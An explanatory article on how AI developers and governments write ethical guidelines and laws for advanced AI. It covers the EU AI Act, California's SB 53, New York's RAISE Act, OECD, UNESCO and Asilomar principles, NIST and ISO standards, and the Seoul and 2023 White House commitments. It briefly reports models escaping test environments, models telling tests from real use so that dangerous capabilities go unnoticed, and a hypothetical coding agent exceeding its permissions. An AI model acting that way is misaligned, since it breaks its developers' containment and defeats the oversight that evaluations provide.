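# How AI developers and governments write ethical guidelines for AGI

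## What ethical guidelines for advanced AI are and who writes them

Ethical guidelines for advanced AI are written statements of how companies should build the most capable AI systems and how companies and governments should use them. Some are a page of promises, while others explain in detail how to obey a law. The companies that the guidelines cover often help write them.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which still applied at the end of the year. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump,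 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Signing is voluntary there too, but a law, the EU AI Act, backs the code. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission (the EU's executive) can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

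### AGI and its official names

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It would be hard to prove in court that a system meets this definition, which is probably one reason official texts seldom use the term and use other names for the AI they regulate.

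artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces the EU's definition of its basic category, the general-purpose AI model, as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. American texts use the term "frontier model", which ordinarily means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. State legislators have defined the term more precisely with a numerical threshold.

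In September 2026, Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers typically use the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order instead uses the definition of AI already in US law, which covers machine-based systems, such as film recommendation programs, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set.

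The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), notes that Trump's order renaming AI does not change the scope of existing statutes, but warns that federal vocabulary may diverge from the terms in industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, while California's governor ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". A guideline that mentions super intelligence without defining it could therefore apply to nearly every AI product on sale or to almost none.

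### How a threshold settles which companies a text covers

Most of these laws sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Compute is a crude proxy for capability, but it has practical advantages. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a yearly review of its definitions, and the criteria for that review in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) help explain the appeal of compute: a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

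The lowest European threshold for training compute is 10^23 FLOP. Above it, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The FAQ equates this threshold with a model of about a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

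California's SB 53 sets an even higher threshold. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Suppose a company with $300 million in revenue trains its first large model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it in Europe and California. The model falls into the top category in Europe but outside the law in California. If the next model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, the company becomes a "frontier developer" in California and must publish a transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It still does not have to publish a safety framework (a policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them) until its revenue passes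 $500 million.

The kind of test also affects which companies are covered. New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by its spending, with a threshold of $100 million in compute costs. It also covered some models trained on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors but few customers would have counted as a large developer under the spending test, but would not under the revenue test.

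Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary, and Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, tells officials to consult industry, scientists and civil society when they do. A developer above 10^25 can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows that the Commission's working paper had proposed 10^22 for the lower European threshold. The final guidelines raised it tenfold, which favours smaller developers.

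### The ladder from principle to statute

Guidelines differ most in what happens when someone ignores them. The first three levels below are what lawyers call soft law, meaning norms that set expectations but aren't directly enforceable. The second level, a voluntary commitment, is a public promise a company makes to a government, with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
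|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Governments, international bodies, groups of researchers | Usually nobody | Criticism |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies and a government, by negotiation | The company, or an auditor it hires | Bad publicity and lost goodwill |
| Standard | Standards bodies, with industry experts | The company, or a paid certifier | Loss of a certificate or a contract |
| Code of practice (EU) | Independent experts, for the Commission | The EU AI Office | The company must prove by other means that it obeys the Act |
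| Statute | A legislature | A regulator, a prosecutor or the courts | Fines or orders |

Governments issue declarations on AI at international summits. The 2023 Bletchley declaration had 28 signatories and dealt largely with safety, while the 2026 New Delhi declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk reports. Standards in the United States come largely from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops them with industry and cannot require anyone to adopt them.

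Voluntary guidelines often get some of their force from binding law. The EU code is an example of co-regulation, in which the law sets the duties and industry helps write the details. Meta declined to sign the code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but it must still comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign get some credit, because the Commission must take their commitments under the code into account when it sets fines.

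California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks, explain in them how they use national and international standards, and follow them. Leading companies had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can enforce.

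Legal penalties can be small relative to a developer's revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster put California's penalties at no more than $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold. New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before its law took effect.

### What governments and developers want from each other

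To write rules, governments need information that often only developers have, such as what a model did in testing, which safeguards failed and what the next model will cost to train. When the European Commission prepared its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, it asked developers, academics, civil society and public authorities for comments in a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025.

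Governments also need access to the models they test. In the United States, access before release has depended on developers' agreement. The newsletter Superintelligence lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have signed testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the EU, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation since 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

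A third reason is that a pledge is faster than a law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but enforcement doesn't begin until January 2027. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills before Congress in mid-September 2026. Two weeks later the six companies signed the accord. A pledge is quick partly because it leaves out the penalties and definitions that legislators argue over.

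Developers want rules they can plan around. Until August 2026, the EU's AI Office treated signatories of its code that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith, and offered to help them bring models to market without delay. In the United States, the worry is that developers will face fifty different state laws. Trump signed an order aimed at preventing this in December 2025, citing the cost of compliance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

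The companies also want public trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that at the White House signing of the accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Remarks at a ceremony are weak evidence of motive, but the companies had reason to worry because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment.

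Signatories of the accord also gain influence over later standards and best practices, because they agreed to meet regularly to establish them. The industry does not always agree on regulation, however. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53 and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents.

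Finally, the government is a customer large enough to set conditions without passing a law. Trump did so in July 2025, when he ordered federal agencies not to use models with ideological biases. In May 2026, the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

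### Timeline, 2017 to December 2026

- January 2017: AI researchers and others publish the Asilomar AI Principles after a conference in California.
- May 2019: The member governments of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopt principles for AI.
- November 2021: UNESCO's member states adopt a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- January 2023: NIST publishes its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.
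- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the Biden White House.
- September 2023: Eight more companies join, as thevergetoday.pages.dev's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* records.
- November 2023: Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration in the United Kingdom.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
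- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- February 2025: The Act's first bans on particular AI practices take effect.
- 10 July 2025: Independent experts deliver the EU code of practice, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.
- 2 August 2025: EU duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
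- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, by the dates in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
- February 2026: The US delegation to the India AI Impact Summit rejects global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
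- 27 March 2026: New York's governor signs the amended RAISE Act.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord, and Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents.
- December 2026: An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps takes effect, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

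## Choosing the existing frameworks to build on

People who draft guidelines for advanced AI usually have too many existing texts to build on. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and reports that firms are unsure which principles, frameworks and standards to follow. Rule-makers have a similar problem. Writing something new may improve on what exists but adds to the confusion, while copying an older text keeps things simpler but makes its faults harder to remove.

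The texts worth considering fall into three groups. Ethical principles name the values that developers should respect. Management standards set out how an organisation should look for and deal with risks. Since 2023, governments and companies have also written texts that cover only the most advanced models, and some of these include conditions for holding a model back. A guideline that borrows from only one group will usually be incomplete.

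### Ethical principles

In May 2019, governments agreed on their first common standard for AI, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD had convened more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The recommendation has five principles. AI should bring inclusive growth and well-being. It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The people who build or run it should be transparent about it, keep it robust, secure and safe, and be accountable for how it works. The document also makes five recommendations to governments, such as funding research and preparing workers.

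OECD recommendations have no legal force, but a government that adheres to one makes a political commitment, and other governments expect it to do its best to follow the recommendation. The principles have still had some influence. G20 leaders welcomed a version of them a month later, and British government guidance drew on them for years, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Lawmakers have used this definition too, and the EU AI Act has nearly the same wording. Lawyers in many countries already recognise it, which makes it more useful to a drafter now that US agencies have to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

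The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in 2023 to make clear that it covers generative AI, and it revised its AI principles in 2024. Under the revision most relevant to very capable systems, there should be mechanisms, where appropriate, that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This leaves open what counts as undue harm, who decides, and how a company would show before release that the mechanism works. The OECD has since published due diligence guidance for responsible AI.

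UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the support of more governments and is more detailed. According to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data, gender and health. States apply it voluntarily.

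UNESCO's text also sets a few outright limits, which the OECD's does not. UNESCO says that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that as a rule people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. These limits are closer to rules than principles, so a drafter can copy them almost verbatim, although "mass surveillance" would still need a definition. UNESCO acknowledges that its values may conflict in practice, but it does not rank them and recommends assessing each case with regard to proportionality and human rights. It also declined to give a single definition of AI, arguing that any definition would have to change with the technology. That is reasonable for an ethical declaration, but a guideline has to make clear which systems it covers.

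The Asilomar AI Principles cover AI that surpasses people, which neither the OECD nor UNESCO wrote about specifically. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published these 23 principles after a 2017 conference in California. Most are on familiar subjects such as privacy and shared benefit, but the last five concern the longer term. Under these, researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's capabilities, and developers should put strict safety and control measures on systems that can improve or copy themselves. Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity rather than a single state or organisation. Under an earlier principle, development teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety.

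California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in a 2018 resolution, but the principles contain no definitions and no procedure for checking compliance. Drafters today can use them mainly as a list of subjects that the intergovernmental texts leave out.

Philosophers have also borrowed from medicine. The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress organised medical ethics around four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed the same four for AI and added a fifth, explicability. Explicability requires that people can understand how a system works and find out who is responsible for it. None of the four older principles explicitly covers the difficulty of explaining what AI models produce, which the medical ethicist Adams describes as a notorious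 ethical problem with no obvious solution.

### What 84 documents had in common

By 2019 there were enough of these lists for researchers to ask whether they were converging. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, international bodies, professional associations and others. The sample included the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's charter, parliamentary reports and the American Medical Association's policy on AI in health care.

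The researchers sorted the ethical terms in these documents into 11 principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half. The same words often had different meanings in different documents, so much of this agreement was only in wording.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Where the documents differed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, use of data, limitations, possible impact, even investments in AI |
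| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether the aim is less bias, more diversity, a right to appeal or fair access to AI's benefits |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | What counts as harm, and whether developers must avoid it at all costs or weigh it against benefits |
| Responsibility | 60 | Who answers for harm: developers, designers, institutions, the industry or even the AI itself |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether technology, more research and awareness, or law should protect it |

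The other six were beneficence (41 documents), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

Some of the differences are conflicts that a drafter would have to settle. Several documents recommended larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. Many recommended building public trust in AI, while one warned against trusting it too much. The recommendations also tended to follow the issuer's interests. Data protection offices and nonprofits proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Companies also wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness or bias.

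The counts show how many documents mention a principle, and they give a statement by the leaders of the G7 the same weight as one by a Finnish bank. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34 of the documents. No African or South American country had issued one of its own, and the list contains none from China. The global convergence that Jobin and colleagues describe was therefore mostly among institutions in rich countries. Their survey also came several years before developers began to publish policies on dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't show how much agreement exists on those. It does suggest that the five common principles will serve as headings almost anywhere, but nearly all the guidance will have to come from the text under each heading.

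### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, started from the same 84 initiatives and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The initiatives' principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, and the OECD and an EU expert group had endorsed similar lists. Mittelstadt argues that the principles work in medicine because of the conditions surrounding them, and that AI development lacks four important ones, so the principles may not work as well for AI.

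Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and the law backs it with a fiduciary duty. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) describes such duties as applying to relationships where one party could take advantage of the other. The stronger party owes loyalty to the weaker, and a breach has legal consequences. An AI company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. AI development has no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first, so ethical decisions become a contest between different interests.

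Doctors have also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and they have revised the answer after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such professional history. They may never learn what harm a design decision caused, because large teams build the systems and the people affected are far away.

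Mittelstadt's argument is strongest on the third difference, which is method. Doctors seldom reason directly from "beneficence", because ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents have turned the principle into working rules, which doctors test and revise. Philosophers call concepts such as "fairness" essentially contested, because reasonable people hold incompatible views of what they require. Even when people agree on the word, each step from principle to rule therefore needs its own justification. Suppose two developers promise to share the benefits of AI fairly. One lets anyone download its model for free. The other fears misuse, so it offers its model only through a paid service, with a discount for poor countries. Both can claim to have kept the promise, and the promise provides no basis for choosing between them.

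Finally, medicine has sanctions. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and patients can sue. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, and the worst their professional associations can do is expel them. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which professional codes had no discernible effect on unethical conduct unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. He also cites an experiment in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Most of this evidence comes from outside AI, but it bears on any guideline that a company can sign without enforcing it.

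Mittelstadt wants binding and visible accountability, and better access for researchers to study real cases inside companies. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products for the public sector such as facial recognition for the police. He also argues that ethics should address organisations and business models as well as individual engineers, and that it is a continuing process that no technical fix will finish. He does not conclude that principles are useless, but he worries about relying on them alone, partly for political reasons. A company can issue a declaration without giving anything up, and doing so improves its reputation and gives policymakers a reason not to regulate.

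Medical ethics also had weak institutions for most of its history and often acquired better ones only after a scandal, so one could object that the comparison is unfair to a young field. But Mittelstadt gives reasons to doubt that AI will mature in the same way. Medicine serves one broad purpose, while developers sell AI to police forces, insurers and hospitals.

Defenders of principles can also point out that principles, besides controlling conduct, give governments a shared vocabulary that officials can later use to write firmer rules. The OECD's text supports this, since its definition of AI ended up in binding European law. Mittelstadt could accept this argument, because he only denies that principles are enough by themselves.

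The most practical reply is to build what is missing, and progress on that has been uneven since 2019. Accountability has improved the most, because the EU AI Act and the laws in California and New York now attach penalties to some duties. Work on method has grown too. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) describe a shift from the "what" of AI ethics to the "how", as defence organisations publish guidance on applying their principles. A duty of loyalty to users is much further off. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* suggests designing conversational agents as fiduciaries, but this remains a proposal, and AI developers still need no licence to practise in the United States or the EU.

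### Management standards

Management standards help an organisation put its principles into daily practice by specifying which questions to ask, in what order, and who should answer them.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that wants to sell a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a customer's servers, could build on this framework.

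- **Govern:** The company decides who is responsible for the agent's risks and who can stop a release, writes these decisions down and trains its staff. This function runs through the other three.
- **Map:** A team describes what the agent is for, who will depend on it and what could go wrong. The agent might delete a customer's database, for example.
- **Measure:** Testers find out how often the agent goes beyond its permissions, and they keep measuring after release.
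- **Manage:** The company ranks the risks and decides whether to fix, limit or accept each one, or to cancel the product. It also prepares for incidents.

NIST breaks each function into more specific outcomes, which a company can use as a checklist. In July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI that covers 12 risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons and confidently stated falsehoods. This is the most useful free material for turning "AI should be safe" into a list of tasks.

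However, the framework has no pass mark, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. If tests show that the agent exceeds its permissions in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, a company that tolerates 10 will release it and one that tolerates none will not, but both will have followed the framework. That flexibility suits a standard meant for every kind of business, but where the public could be harmed, a guideline needs a limit that doesn't depend on each organisation's tolerance.

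ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is stricter in form. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people and society, audit itself, have its managers review the results, and correct what is wrong. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex. An outside auditor can certify that the management system meets the standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

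An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has a process and follows it. It does not show that any particular model is safe, and it covers only the part of the business that the company submitted for certification. ISO also sells its standards, so the public must pay to read what a certified company has promised to do. A drafter who relies on ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore restate the important requirements in the guideline.

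*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended Chinese national standard from April 2025 for generative AI services. The standard includes quantitative thresholds for tests before release and covers 31 categories of risk, which concern content, discrimination, fair commercial conduct, individual rights and reliability. A standard can therefore include a pass mark, though this one was not designed for catastrophic risks.

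### Texts for the most advanced models

In October 2023, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of talks known as the Hiroshima Process. Under its 11 actions, developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, watch for misuse after release, report publicly on what their systems can do, share information about incidents, secure their models against theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. The code is more specific than the OECD's principles, but it does not define danger levels or require a company to withhold a model that turns out to be too risky.

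In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. It is a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and incident management. Companies answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes the answers. Because every company answers the same questions, readers can compare the answers, which is difficult with reports that each company designs for itself, though the answers are still self-reported.

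Companies promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. It presents the commitments as building on the Hiroshima code and the earlier American pledges. Nvidia, the start-up Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

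In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. Each framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, and monitor how close its models are to reaching them. It can define a threshold by the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

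In the strongest promise, a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk back below the threshold. Suppose a company's threshold is that a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests before release show that it does. The company may add safeguards and test again, and it can release the model if the help is gone, but otherwise it has to stop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons.

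The weak point is that the company makes nearly every decision itself. It sets the threshold, taking advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". It runs or commissions the tests and interprets the results. It may change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly. It may also withhold details from the public if releasing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. One clause requires it to explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, "if at all", so a company can comply by saying that no outsiders take part.

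The Seoul commitments also define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen slightly behind could argue that the commitments no longer apply to its models. Keeping the commitments depends on measuring dangerous capabilities, which is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. A drafter who borrows the Seoul wording can partly fix these problems by naming who sets the thresholds and who outside the company checks the tests.

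In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed similar safety commitments at home under a state-backed industry alliance. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies pledged to assess models before releasing them to the public and to test them throughout their life cycle, including through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A new version in July 2025 added the risk of misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

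The Chinese government's guidance has moved in the same direction. A national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response team published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later as version 2.0. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its applications and those to society, and grades them by the setting, the scale of use and the system's level of intelligence. Those risks include weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. A drafter who wants a text that both Chinese and Western developers could accept can start with these two risks, because European and Californian rules also cover them.

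Zhang and colleagues think China lacks a link between measured capabilities and planned responses. They say its rules aim mainly at harmful content and security problems, and they recommend that regulators require safety frameworks of the kind that companies promised at Seoul. Regulators could use as a model the risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can lead to limits on development or release. China's rules are legally binding, unlike the Seoul commitments. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

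The table compares the main texts by what a drafter could take from each.

| Text | Author and date | Legal force | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Governments, 2019, revised 2024 | None; political commitment | Definitions and headings | No way to test compliance |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 193 states, 2021 | None; voluntary for states | Limits on government use, rights of people affected | No single definition of AI |
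| Asilomar AI Principles | Researchers and a nonprofit, 2017 | None | Subjects specific to superhuman AI | No definitions or procedure |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, 2023 | Voluntary | Turning aims into tasks | No limit on acceptable risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies, 2023 | Voluntary; auditors can certify | Outside checks on a company's process | Certifies the process, not the model |
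| Hiroshima code | G7, 2023 | Voluntary | Comparable public reporting | No thresholds |
| Seoul commitments | Companies with two governments, 2024 | Voluntary | Thresholds and a promise to hold back | Companies judge themselves |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies, 2025 | Not binding | Common ground with Chinese developers | No planned response to a measured capability |

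### Transparency, from a principle to a duty

Transparency was the most common principle in the 2019 survey, and legislators have found it the easiest to turn into law. Its development from principle to law shows what a drafter has to add at each stage and what can be lost.

Under the OECD's transparency principle, "AI Actors should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems." The information they disclose should be meaningful, appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. It should give people a general understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do, and let them know when they are dealing with one. Where feasible and useful, it should explain what led to a particular output, and it should enable people harmed by an output to challenge it. Few would object to any of this, but an inspector could not tell from the text which document to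 ask a company for, or when the company should have written it.

The Hiroshima code turns the principle into a specific action. It recommends that developers publicly report their advanced systems' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, with a transparency report for every significant new release. The signatories at Seoul promised almost the same thing. The inspector now knows to ask for a report and roughly what it should contain, but not which releases are significant or how much detail is enough. A company also faces no penalty for publishing only generalities.

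California's SB 53 requires developers to post a transparency report prominently on their websites before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

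An inspector can check most of this in an afternoon, including whether the report was on the website on the day of release and whether it lists the intended uses. Checking the accuracy of a risk assessment summary takes much longer, and developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they describe what they removed and why. The law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which the inspector can compare with their conduct.

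Each stage made transparency easier to test, but also narrower. The Hiroshima action covers a model's limitations, but California's basic list has no entry for them. Under the OECD principle, people harmed by an output should be able to challenge it, but the transparency report makes no provision for them. UNESCO had gone further than the OECD, recommending that people have access to the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and be able to put their case to a named member of staff with the power to correct it. A drafter could make that testable too, for instance by requiring a company to name the person and answer within 30 days. SB 53 was written for catastrophic risks, so legislators had little reason to include such a duty, but a drafter who copies only California's list will leave it out without having decided to.

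## Agreeing voluntary pledges in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on advanced AI, so its national guidelines have mostly come from talks between the White House and a few companies. The Biden administration negotiated a list of commitments in 2023. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered a voluntary review of new models before release, and in September Trump signed an accord that the head of one of the companies had drafted. The companies had to consent each time, which gave them influence over the result. The three efforts differed considerably in how long they took, who was chosen to take part and what role officials played.

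### The eight commitments of 2023

On 4 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and told them they had a responsibility to make their products safe. The administration then worked out a list of commitments with the industry and announced it on 21 July with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. White House staff also consulted 20 foreign governments, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July to discuss AI's risks, but only the companies had to agree to the final wording.

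They promised to do eight things:

1. Test models before release, using both their own and outside red teams, for risks such as biological misuse and hacking.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks and dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal staff.
4. Give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws.
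5. Develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of significant new models.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The fifth and sixth pledges are the easiest to check because they call for a watermark and a report, which either exist or do not. However, the watermark pledge left out AI-written text. The second pledge only commits a company to work towards sharing information, and the eighth describes something the companies already wanted to do.

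In the July version, the commitments that mention particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. That wording suited the companies that had built those models, but it would have had little relevance to most of the eight that joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The September version therefore compared each new model with the most advanced one the same company had already produced.

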